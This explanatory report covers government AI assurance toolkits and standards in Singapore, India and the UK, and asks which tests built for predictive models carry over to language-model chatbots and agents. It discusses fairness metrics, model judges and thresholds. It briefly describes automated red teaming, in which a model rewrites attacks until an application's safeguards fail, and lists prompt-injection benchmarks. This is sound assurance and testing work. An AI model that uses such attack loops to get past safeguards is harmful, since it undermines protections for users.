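# Government AI assurance tools and frontier models: why the tools lag and which methods carry over

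## What is AI assurance, and what does a test need from the system it tests?

AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements. The evidence can come from tests on the running system, an audit, or a review of documents. The word comes from accountancy, and specialists in cyber security and quality management adopted it before anyone applied it to AI. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) splits the work into three steps: measuring how a system behaves, evaluating what the measurements mean for risk and compliance, and communicating the result to people who have to rely on it.

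The Dutch welfare system is a well-known example of what can happen without this work. Local and national agencies used machine-learning models to flag people who might be committing fraud. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), those people did not know that an algorithm was scoring them and could not look up their scores. Outside auditors later found that immigration status, single parenthood or debt could trigger an investigation. Relying on an algorithm, the national authorities wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021.

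### Terms

A toolkit is software, a checklist or both, which a government or another body publishes so that others can assess an AI system. A standard is an agreed way of doing something, which an organisation such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes down by consensus. Some standards define terms, some describe test methods or management processes, and some set thresholds that a product has to reach. An audit for bias may use one standard for the meaning of "bias", another for the metric and a third for how much bias is acceptable before the system goes into use. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

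Most toolkits mix technical tests with process checks. A technical test involves running the system on inputs and scoring what it does. A process check is a question about what an organisation did or documented, which an assessor can answer without running the system. AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, contains both. Its technical test for explainability, as Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* describes it, calculates how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. The matching process check is whether the developer documented why it chose that model. Another process check, in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, covers in-house policy on communicating with consumers. The evidence is the policy document itself, so a company could pass this check even if its system gives wrong answers.

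A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. NIST, the US standards agency, adds in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* that the search is structured and often takes place in a controlled setting with the developers' help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the fixed inputs of a benchmark with red teaming, which is dynamic and adversarial. A benchmark score gives a success rate over a defined set of tasks, whereas one successful attack proves that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns regulators against using "red-teaming" as a synonym for testing, because a legal requirement to red-team would be wide open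 to interpretation.

Even specialists don't yet agree on what assurance terms mean. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Singapore, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks. It notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. When NIST published its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, it was still inviting comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, Thinks Strategy and Insight noted that British organisations can mean different things by the same assurance term. A buyer who is told that a product "passed its evaluation" therefore learns little until the seller explains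 what kind of evaluation it was.

The difference between a model and a system also matters for testing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a content filter and a chat interface. For example, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and one such model can be used in thousands of systems that behave differently.

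Regulators use assurance to check that organisations comply with the rules of their sector. Buyers use it to compare products, and NIST names procurement specialists among the intended readers of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on its draft testing guide. Deployers, the organisations that put a system into service, test what they have built or bought. Outside testers do the same work for a client or for the public. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK assurance market and puts the market's gross value added in 2024 at about £1.01 billion. The quality of what these companies sell is unclear, and the roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

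### One benefits service, three systems

What a tester can use depends on the system's design. A government office could use any of three designs to help handle benefit claims.

| | Predictive model | Language-model application | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The same fields for every claim | A question in the claimant's own words, with earlier messages and official guidance | A letter, then whatever the database returns |
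| Output | Approve or refuse | Free text | A series of actions ending in a payment |
| What counts as correct | A match with a recorded decision | Agreement with the guidance, with nothing important missing | The right payment, reached by permitted steps |
| What the tester can see | Everything for the owner, little for an outsider | Questions and answers, seldom the inside of the model | The transcript, and the database afterwards |

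A predictive model returns a class or a number for each case. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the British benefit Universal Credit, runs one close to the "approve or refuse" design. New claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment, and DWP provided 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model takes live claim data and returns the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee then approves or declines each high-risk request without seeing the score or knowing that the model referred it.

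In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee then refuses payment. This standard is weaker than it first appears because the employee may be wrong, and requests that nobody reviews have no decision to score against. To fill part of this gap, DWP sends a random control group of requests to the same employees. By that comparison, the model is about three times better at identifying fraud risk than random selection. DWP's analysts can repeat this calculation, but outsiders can't, because DWP withheld the model's architecture, version, training data and frequency of use from its record.

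A language-model application is a product built on a large language model, with its own instructions, data sources and filters. The Government Digital Service (GDS) launched one, GOV.UK Chat, on 14 May 2026 (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). Its engineers explain in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that it uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search by meaning finds relevant guidance and a language model writes an answer from it. The input includes the user's earlier messages as well as the current question. The UK government's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises users to clear those messages before changing the subject, since this makes answers more accurate. Two claimants who type the same question can therefore give the system different inputs if their earlier messages differ.

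There is no file of right answers for such a product. For example, a claimant might ask how large an advance can be. The maximum is the amount of the first estimated payment, but what a claimant can get depends on their circumstances. An answer that gives only the maximum is true but could mislead someone planning next week's rent. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* reports that GOV.UK Chat's answers outside the accuracy measure were often partly correct in this sense. Two answers can also mean the same thing in different words, and the best automated tools for recognising this are themselves language models. Testers who use one as a grader, or model judge, have to check its marks against human ones.

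GDS used both subject experts and automated tools to test GOV.UK Chat. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* describes a manual review of more than 1,000 question-and-answer pairs during the pilots and gives an answer rate of 88% for questions within the product's scope. The accuracy and answer rates need to be read together because a product can raise its accuracy by declining hard questions.

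GOV.UK Chat runs on a model that belongs to an outside company, Anthropic. GDS can inspect its own instructions and the guidance that the search retrieved, but an independent tester may have even less access. NIST (2025) defines the "application" that its ARIA testing programme examines as a generative system to which NIST has API access, which lets it send inputs and receive outputs. Red teaming can work through such a connection. In a written answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the GOV.UK Chat team had carried out red teaming with the government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. She added that the product had blocked every attempt to get round its safeguards during the October 2025 pilot. That is encouraging, but a more persistent attacker might still get round them.

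An agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as a browser, a database or code. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) describes agents starting to handle permits, benefits claims and document checks. Suppose an office gives an agent a claimant's letter reporting a rent increase, and lets it query the claims database and issue a payment. The agent extracts the name and the new rent, finds the claim, calculates the difference and pays it. The tester chooses the letter and sets up the database, but the agent's queries determine which records come back. If the agent searches under a misspelt name, it may retrieve another person's claim and rely on the wrong record in every later step.

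An agent acts correctly only if it reaches the right result by acceptable steps. It must pay the proper sum into the proper account once, without breaking a rule along the way, such as by opening a neighbour's file. The tester's main evidence is the transcript, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and messages. The tester also needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of the office's software in which a wrong payment costs nobody any money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left agent testing outside the scope of its guide because the agent's reliability, its supporting software and the design of the sandbox raise separate methodological questions.

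### What older tests assume

Tests written with predictive models in mind take up to six things for granted.

1. A fixed set of input features. Every claim arrives as the same named fields, so a tester can change one field, hold the rest still and see whether the output moves.
2. One discrete output. The model returns a single class or number for each case, and a program can score it by simple comparison.
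3. Ground truth. Somebody has the correct answer for every test case on file before the test begins.
4. Known group membership. A tester who wants to compare the treatment of men and women has to know which claimants are which. DWP struggled with this even for its predictive model. Too few of the claimants it flagged had answered its optional equality questions to reach its 70% threshold, so DWP could measure only one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects: age, which it worked out from dates of birth.
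5. Repeatable behaviour. The same input produces the same output tomorrow, so one run per case is enough. Evaluators of language models often make several attempts at each item instead, and in its report AI 800-3 NIST used results from 22 frontier models to show how to put a more precise margin of error on the scores.
6. Access to the model. The toolkit runs beside the model, on the owner's machines and with the owner's data. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as a safeguard in AI Verify, since owners test their own systems and need not reveal code or training data. Outside testers have to ask for access, and the UK government reports that firms may refuse on grounds of commercial confidentiality.

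The last assumption has long been a problem for research on public services, whatever the technology. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of real decision data, notes that few independent evaluations exist of the systems employment and welfare offices actually run.

Few methods need all six assumptions. Measuring accuracy, for example, requires a comparable output and a ground truth, but the tester doesn't need to know anyone's sex or age. A single broken assumption may therefore make one method unusable without affecting another.

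### Three verdicts

A method built for predictive models carries over to generative systems and agents if testers can use the same procedure and read the result in the same way. It carries over with a redesign if the question still makes sense but testers have to replace part of the procedure, such as the inputs or the way of judging an answer. For example, GOV.UK Chat's accuracy figure is still the share of answers that are right, but experts and automated tools judged the answers, whereas a predictive model's answers would be checked against stored labels.

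A method fails if its calculation cannot start, or if it produces a number that has no bearing on the requirement. The second failure is harder to notice because software will often return a score for a system it wasn't designed to test. Evaluators say such a test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. A method can also work better for a chat assistant than for an agent that makes payments.

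## What were the first government toolkits built to test?

Singapore and India both published AI assurance tools early and designed them for predictive models that work on tables of data, such as a model that scores loan applicants. Singapore's AI Verify gives a company a report on its model but no overall grade. India's standard also turns the results into a fairness score.

### AI Verify in Singapore

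Two Singaporean agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched AI Verify in May 2022 as a "minimum viable product", an early version with just enough features for companies to try and comment on. The Ministry of Communications and Information's launch statement, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), names ten organisations that had already tested it or given feedback, including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. The ministry said AI Verify would check a company's claims about its own system, but would not define ethical standards or guarantee that the system was safe or free from bias.

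Future of Privacy Forum noted that AI Verify was still in its pilot phase almost a year later. Its developers put the code on GitHub on 7 June 2023, according to AI Verify Foundation. A primer from the same month, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, limits the software to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It could test models for binary classification (default or no default), multiclass classification (one of several categories) and regression (a number, such as next year's income). The primer says the toolkit "cannot test generative AI/LLMs" (large language models). AI Verify was six months old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Singapore later built separate tools for language-model applications.

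AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page sample of what a company received. It covers an invented company whose model predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The report identifies a test dataset file and a saved model file, which is a simple logistic regression. A company that rents a language model from a supplier usually has no model file to load.

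The framework covers 11 principles, and three of them have a technical test.

To test explainability, the software runs SHAP, a feature attribution method, on every prediction and draws a bar for each input feature, with longer bars for features that had more influence. The sample model has eight features, including income, loan amount, gender and race. The advice below the chart covers how much of this information the company should disclose to its stakeholders, but not the more obvious question of whether a lender should use race at all.

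**Robustness.** In this perturbation test, the software alters the test data to try to change the model's predictions, then measures accuracy again. Accuracy fell from 50% to 26% in the sample, and the report recommends adding noise to the training data. The initial 50% was already poor, no better than a coin toss on a two-way decision.

**Fairness.** Group fairness metrics compare a model's outcomes or error rates between groups of people. The user picks metrics with the help of a decision tree and chooses which personal characteristics to examine. In the sample, the company chose gender and two metrics. The false discovery rate, the share of predictions of a given class that are wrong, differed between the two genders by 0.04 for one class and 0.01 for the other. The negative predictive value, the share of predictions against a class that are right, differed by 0.006 and 0.026. The company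 did not test fairness by race, even though race was one of the model's inputs.

These tests rely on most of the assumptions that suit a predictive model. SHAP needs a fixed list of features, the robustness and fairness tests need the correct answer for every applicant, and the fairness test also needs each applicant's gender. AI Verify has no technical test for repeatability. It covers that principle with 15 process checks, including whether the company has checked that the same input produces the same output.

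The company in the sample answered "yes" to 32 of the 85 process checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. It gave no reason for some of the gaps, and the software produced the report anyway. The summary page shows that three out of three technical tests ran "successfully", which means only that the software finished its calculations. AI Verify has no pass mark, and the company itself decides whether a fairness gap is small enough to accept. A hurried buyer could easily read the summary as three passes.

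### India's fairness standard

India's standard covers only fairness, but in more detail. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a technical body under the Department of Telecommunications, opened a consultation in March 2022 and issued a draft that December, according to nasscom (2023), India's technology industry association. OpenGov Asia dates the final standard, TEC 57050:2023, to 7 July 2023. Communications Today reported that the Centre planned to make the assessment voluntary.

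Laws often require AI to be fair without specifying how to measure fairness. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, give the EU's AI Act as an example and argue that a law needs four further layers to work in practice: a standard, an assessment procedure, tools and certification. India's standard was meant to supply the first two, including a route to certification.

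Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe how an assessment works:

1. The assessor completes a questionnaire about possible sources of bias in the data, the model and the setting where people will use it. The answers put the system at high, medium or low risk, which affects how much test data the assessor needs and how large a gap is acceptable.
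2. The assessor selects fairness metrics that suit the system and sets a threshold for each.
3. The assessor tests the system in several scenarios and compares outcomes across protected attributes, the personal characteristics on which the law restricts unequal treatment, such as sex or ethnicity.

The standard then combines the metrics into a Bias Index for each protected attribute and a single Fairness Score for the system. Both come from *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022), whose first author worked at the Centre. The paper uses five metrics, each of which compares a "privileged" group, such as men, with an "unprivileged" group, such as women.

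| Metric | Data | Comparison | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Training data | Share of each group with the favourable outcome, as a difference | 0 |
| Disparate impact | Training data | The same two shares, as a ratio | 1 |
| Equal opportunity difference | Model's predictions | Share of people who merit the favourable outcome and get it | 0 |
| Equal mis-opportunity difference | Model's predictions | Share of people who don't merit the favourable outcome but get it | 0 |
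| Average odds difference | Model's predictions | Mean of the two gaps in the model's predictions | 0 |

The Bias Index for protected attribute i is:

BIᵢ = √( Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ − M′ⱼ)² / n )

Here Mᵢⱼ is the value of metric j for that attribute, M′ⱼ is the metric's ideal value and n is the number of metrics. The assessor subtracts the ideal from each value, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. The Fairness Score does the same with the indexes of all m attributes and subtracts the result from 1:

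FS = 1 − √( Σᵢ BIᵢ² / m )

A perfectly fair system would have a Bias Index of 0 for every attribute and a Fairness Score of 1. Agarwal and colleagues use a 10% tolerance, so they count an index of up to 0.1 as unbiased and a score of at least 0.9 as fair. They compare this with a rule in US employment guidelines that allows a 20% gap.

To test the formulas, they trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Marital status showed the largest bias. About 45% of married people in the data earned more than that, against 6% of unmarried people, which gives a statistical parity difference of −0.38 and a disparate impact of 0.14. The gaps in the model's predictions were 0.41, 0.25 and −0.33. The average squared distance of these five values from their ideals is 0.245, and its square root, the Bias Index, is 0.49.

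They then resampled the data to even out one attribute at a time and trained a new model on each version.

| Census data | Bias Index, race | Bias Index, gender | Bias Index, marital status | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Balanced for race | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Balanced for gender | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Balanced for marital status | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

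Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the scores correctly identify bias, because the index drops for whichever attribute they balanced. But part of that drop is automatic, because balancing the data moves both training-data metrics to their ideal values, whatever the model then does. After balancing for race, the Bias Index for race fell from 0.19 to 0.05, yet the racial gap in how often the model recognised high earners grew from 0.5 to 9.9 percentage points and now disadvantaged white people. An assessor who looked only at the index would have missed the wider gap.

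Disparate impact also tends to dominate the index because it is a ratio, which can be far from 1 even when the difference between two rates is small. In a set of insurance customers, about 10% of women and 14% of men had the favourable outcome. The model's predictions showed gaps of around one percentage point or less, and the paper finds no significant gender bias. The Fairness Score is still 0.888, just below the paper's threshold for a fair system.

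If a developer refuses to hand over its training data, the certifier following the 2022 procedure skips both training-data metrics, uses a test set that is as balanced as possible and records the omission on the certificate. Leaving those two metrics out of the original census results would cut the Bias Index for race from 0.19 to 0.03, changing the rating from biased to unbiased for the same model. Certificates issued with and without training data are therefore hard to compare.

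The single Fairness Score can also hide a problem with one attribute. A system with an index of 0.15 for race and 0 for two other attributes would score 0.91 and count as fair overall. A buyer should also ask for the separate indexes, which would reveal the problem. Somebody also has to decide which attributes to protect and which group counts as privileged, and Agarwal and colleagues are concerned that a developer could make those choices to get a good score.

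### Nishpaksh

In *Nishpaksh*, Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) present what they call the country's first open-source tool to follow the standard, a web dashboard that leads the user through the three stages. The opening survey covers seven areas, from data collection to human oversight, and rates the risk in each on a five-point scale. The user then states the type of model and its task, and picks metrics and thresholds. Finally, the software calculates the metrics, adds 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, and compiles a report in the format that the Centre uses for certification.

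Prakash and colleagues tested Nishpaksh on COMPAS, an American dataset of criminal defendants that records who reoffended within two years. They trained three logistic regression models. The "fair" baseline had a constraint meant to even out favourable predictions between groups. The other two had no such constraint, and used race-related and gender-related features respectively. In the table below, the ideal value is 0 in every row, and normalised disparate impact is disparate impact minus 1. The last row applies the 2022 Bias Index formula to the five figures above it.

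| Metric | "Fair" baseline | Race-bias model | Gender-bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Normalised disparate impact | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalised odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |
| Bias Index (2022 formula) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

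In the figures Prakash and colleagues report, the race-bias model is closer to parity than the baseline on all five metrics, and its Bias Index is less than half as large. Yet they write that the baseline is closest to parity and that the other two models are noticeably worse. Swapped column headings might explain the mismatch. The equalised odds row is also inconsistent with the paper's definitions, which require equalised odds to be at least twice the size of the average odds difference. The table gives the same size for both.

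The paper doesn't report a Bias Index or Fairness Score for any of the models, although the standard exists to produce these numbers. In the 2022 formula, M′ was the metric's ideal value, but here it is the baseline model's value. The baseline therefore gets a perfect index of 0 by definition, and the race-bias model gets 0.20 for differing from it, even where the difference is an improvement. Two assessors, each following a different one of the two papers, would rank these models in opposite orders.

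The software's survey, standard metrics and common report format could still save an assessor time. But the experiment is weak evidence that Nishpaksh can distinguish a fair model from a biased one. It also provides little evidence about the features meant for India, such as checks for data that stands in for caste or region, because the defendants in COMPAS are American.

### Extending the standard beyond tables

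Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, two of whom work at the Centre, acknowledge that the standard concentrates on tabular data and supervised learning. In their 2025 paper, they propose adding tests for images, text and generative AI.

For images, assessors could record what each picture shows in a table, such as the apparent age and gender of each person, and then run the familiar statistics. They could also train a model on one collection of images and test it on others, because a sharp drop in performance may point to a bias in the first collection. Another option is to use maps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction.

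For text, the proposal includes the Word Embedding Association Test. Language software represents each word as a list of numbers, or embedding, and words with related meanings have similar lists. The test measures, for example, whether the embedding for "engineer" is closer to the one for "he" than to the one for "she". A later version does the same for whole sentences. Assessors could also run a perturbation test by swapping the gendered words in a test set and checking whether the model performs equally well on both versions.

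The suggestions for large language models reuse some of these ideas and add others. An assessor could ask a model to write about different groups and use a second model to score the answers for negative sentiment or toxicity. This method suits concerns such as one raised by research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, in which ChatGPT associated leadership more strongly with men when it wrote letters of recommendation. An assessor could also compare the probabilities that a model gives to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

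An outside tester can collect and score answers through an API, but comparing embeddings or sentence probabilities requires information from inside the model. Each new measure would also need an ideal value before it could enter the Bias Index. For toxicity, assessors would have to decide whether the goal is equal scores across groups or low scores for every group, because a model that insults all groups equally would meet the first goal.

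The paper lists candidate methods but doesn't test them. A year later, Nishpaksh was still designed for tables, with images and text planned for future versions. Meanwhile, in late 2024, the Centre proposed a voluntary standard on a different subject, the robustness of AI in telecom networks, according to *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development*. International standards bodies were also still concentrating on predictive models. In October 2024, ISO/IEC (2024) published TS 12791, a specification on treating unwanted bias whose title restricts it to "classification and regression machine learning tasks".

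### The World Privacy Forum's survey

Some of the early tools had faults even when assessors used them on predictive models. The best-known evidence comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a survey by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. The survey is the source of the 38% figure that the UK government repeated in its assurance roadmap.

Kaye and Dixon looked at more than 30 tools and related items, mainly from governments and international organisations. They kept the 18 that fully met their definition of an AI governance tool, a way of "mapping, measuring, or managing AI systems and their risks" that puts principles of trustworthy AI into practice. The definition covers anything from a questionnaire to software. They then searched each tool for three methods that researchers had criticised: SHAP and LIME, which attribute a model's output to its features, and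 the four-fifths rule, an American test for discrimination in hiring that some software applies to other decisions and other countries. They also counted tools that named one of three fairness packages with links to that rule, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360.

Seven of the 18 tools met at least one of these conditions. AI Verify qualified because its software runs SHAP and its 2022 pilot document listed AI Fairness 360 as part of the package. The other six came from Chile's procurement agency, the Inter-American Development Bank, the Indian policy institute NITI Aayog, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the US Government Accountability Office and the OECD.

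This is a useful warning, but the percentage is less precise than it looks. Kaye and Dixon counted any tool that would "mention, recommend, or incorporate" a method, so a passing reference counted as much as working software. The American document only gives AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance an agency might consider. Chile's bidding terms mention LIME as a possible way to explain a model, and the Indian paper mentions both LIME and SHAP. Leaving out those three would reduce the count to four of 18, or 22%. Kaye and Dixon also counted Singapore's monetary authority, even though it warned in one of its documents that such explanation methods "may themselves introduce bias".

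The OECD's entry is a catalogue of tools made by others. Kaye and Dixon found 15 problematic items in it but counted the catalogue as one tool. Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, agreed with the concerns. She added that the organisation could not vet every item and did not endorse the ones it listed.

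The 18 tools were also not a random sample, and Kaye and Dixon say nobody knows exactly how many tools exist. They did not measure whether any of the seven had led to a wrong decision. The UK roadmap's reference to metrics that could cause harm is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

Kaye and Dixon finished their research on 31 October 2023 and planned to update the report regularly. Their 38% figure describes the tools as they were then. At least one of the seven has since changed, as AI Verify Foundation released an updated testing framework in May 2025.

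## Which public toolkits now test language-model applications?

Singapore, China and Japan have each published tests for products that generate free text. Singapore's are the most detailed, but the organisation that deploys the product sets the pass mark. China has national pass marks. Japan has a guide and a free tool but no pass marks yet.

### Project Moonshot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched Project Moonshot in 2024 as the generative AI counterpart to AI Verify, which tests predictive models. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, has developed Moonshot further. The open-source software runs benchmarks and red teaming on language models and on applications built with them.

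AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes how to test an application for leaks of private data. The user connects Moonshot to the application, selects a "cookbook" (a set of tests for one risk), connects a model to act as judge (OpenAI's GPT-4o in this example), and chooses how many prompts to send. The judge marks the answers, and Moonshot converts the score into a grade from A to E. Users have to decide for themselves what is acceptable. They can also download every prompt, answer and mark, which will be more useful to a developer than the grade.

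AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the tests available for each risk. These are the main ones:

| Risk | Test | Prompts | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | MMLU, exam questions from 57 subject areas | 17,487 | Answer key |
| Hallucination | Facts About Singapore | 276 | Answer key |
| Undesirable content | AILuminate, covering 12 hazards such as hate and self-harm | 900 | Llama Guard 2, a small model trained to spot unsafe text |
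| Data disclosure | AILuminate, privacy | 100 | GPT-4o |
| Adversarial prompts | CyberSecEval, prompt injections | 251 | GPT-4o |

A good grade can mean less than it seems to. Both hallucination tests use multiple-choice questions, but IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) warns that such questions alone give no meaningful result for a free-form chatbot. The data disclosure test is also limited, because what an application can leak depends on what it can access, such as customer records. IMDA acknowledges that generic public benchmarks don't cover this, so an application could get an A and still disclose a customer's file.

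The Starter Kit also lists ten "core benchmarks" for common situations. In January 2026, two were available in Moonshot and six were still in development, including one on Singapore's law.

Benchmarks are best at catching failures that testers have already anticipated. IMDA recommends adding red teaming to test long conversations and find unforeseen failures. In automated red teaming, a language model writes an attack, scores the application's reply and rewrites the attack until the safeguards fail or the tester stops.

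Finding rare failures by sending prompts at random takes many prompts. The kit estimates that detecting a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, with 99.99% confidence, takes roughly 10,000 prompts. That figure is too low, because 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

### The Starter Kit

The Starter Kit is a set of voluntary guidelines for text applications such as chatbots and summarisers. IMDA drew on tests at more than 30 companies and comments from more than 60 before publishing version 1.0 in January 2026. It covers five risks:

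- hallucination and inaccuracy
- bias in decision making
- undesirable content, such as hate speech or instructions for a crime
- data leakage
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which try to override the application's safeguards.

The method has three steps. The organisation first identifies which risks matter for its product, decides how much testing they need and sets a threshold for each. It then runs the tests. Finally, it compares the results with the thresholds and studies the failures before deciding whether to launch.

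In the second step, IMDA separates output testing from component testing. In output testing, the tester treats the application as a black box, sending a question and judging the reply as a user would. In component testing, the tester examines individual parts, such as the filter that screens questions, the standing instructions to the model, or the search that finds relevant documents. The tester can try one part alone, or switch it off and see how the whole application changes.

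Component tests help explain bad answers, and they can also expose answers that were right by luck. For example, a chatbot's search may return the wrong documents, but the chatbot may still answer correctly from what its model learned in training. It could then give a wrong answer as soon as the company changes its policy.

### One test, from documents to threshold

Suppose a company has a chatbot that answers employees' questions from its personnel policies. A test based on the kit would go as follows.

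1. **Write the questions.** The tester collects questions that employees are likely to ask, along with the expected answers. IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. A language model can draft them from the policy documents.
2. **Record the run.** For each question, the tester saves the chatbot's answer and the passages that the search retrieved.
3. **Score the answer.** A person or a language model splits the answer into separate claims and compares them with the expected answer. Precision is the share of the chatbot's claims that are correct. Completeness is the number of correct claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer.
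4. **Score the search.** The tester compares the retrieved passages with those that the search should have found. Precision here is the share of retrieved passages that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the search retrieved.
5. **Score the grounding.** This is the share of the chatbot's claims that the retrieved passages support.
6. **Compare with the threshold.** The company set this before the test, for example at 90% precision across all the answers.

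For example, suppose an employee asks the chatbot about parental leave. The expected answer has five facts: who qualifies, the length of the leave, the pay, the notice period and the form to fill in. The chatbot gets the first three right, gives the wrong notice period and leaves out the form. Its precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and its completeness is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

The search should have found two passages, the current leave policy and the current application procedure. It returned four: the current policy, an old version of the procedure and two irrelevant pages. Its precision is 25% and its recall is 50%. The wrong notice period came from the old procedure, so the retrieved passages support all four of the chatbot's claims and the grounding score is 100%.

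A company that measured only grounding would have approved this answer. Together, the scores suggest that the problem is the search and the outdated file, so rewriting the model's instructions would not help. IMDA advises testers to prioritize recall, because models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant passages. If recall is high and the answers are still poor, the search may be returning too much.

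### Why the kit has no universal pass mark

IMDA rejects a single baseline because an error does much more harm in some applications than in others. An invented fact matters little in a poetry app but could injure someone who relies on a medical chatbot. Each organisation therefore sets its own thresholds. It can compare its product with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version of the product.

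The one partial exception is content such as terrorist material or child sexual abuse, for which the kit sets the threshold at zero failures on the benchmark. IMDA adds that a product that passes may still produce such content in unusual cases.

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, by default passes an application if at least 95% of its responses are safe. The full suite has 1,600 prompts, so an application could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. Agencies can change the threshold. They are also expected to investigate any failure that could seriously mislead a citizen, whatever the overall score.

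IMDA tells organisations to choose thresholds before testing so that they can't adjust them to fit the results. They may still relax a threshold later if they document the evidence for doing so, for instance that another safeguard would catch the error. This is sensible, but the company being tested also decides what counts as passing. A buyer who hears that two chatbots both "met the baseline" can't tell which is safer without seeing both thresholds and both sets of questions.

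Small test sets make such comparisons even harder. If 95 of 100 randomly chosen prompts get a safe response, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The kit recommends repeated runs and confidence intervals, but a letter grade does not show this uncertainty.

### How a model judge can err

To use a language model as a judge, the tester gives it the marking criteria, the application's answer and any expected answer, and asks for a verdict. A model judge can treat "couch" and "sofa" as synonyms, and it is faster and cheaper than a human expert.

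The judge may have the same weaknesses as the product it is evaluating. IMDA notes that judges can miss nuance, give different verdicts on different runs and score longer answers more highly. In a guest article for the AI Verify Foundation, Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC adds that a judge could favour answers from its own family of models, though PwC had not observed this in its tests.

Unclear instructions can also make a score ambiguous. A "faithfulness" score, for example, might measure whether the source supports each claim or only whether the source contradicts it. A personnel chatbot that invents a rule on a subject the handbook doesn't mention would fail under the first definition but pass under the second. A judge may also give every fact equal weight. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy report summary, which may be useless if it omits the number of polyps,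 even if everything else is right.

The usual remedy is to have experts mark a sample of the same answers and compare their marks with the judge's. IMDA also recommends reading the failed answers, since a very low score may come from a faulty judge. This will expose a judge that is too strict, but the experts also need to read some of the answers that passed to catch one that is too lenient.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

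Much of this advice comes from a trial that IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, by May they had paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and included banks, a hospital and an airport. Twelve of the applications were for internal users, and 12 had a human in the workflow.

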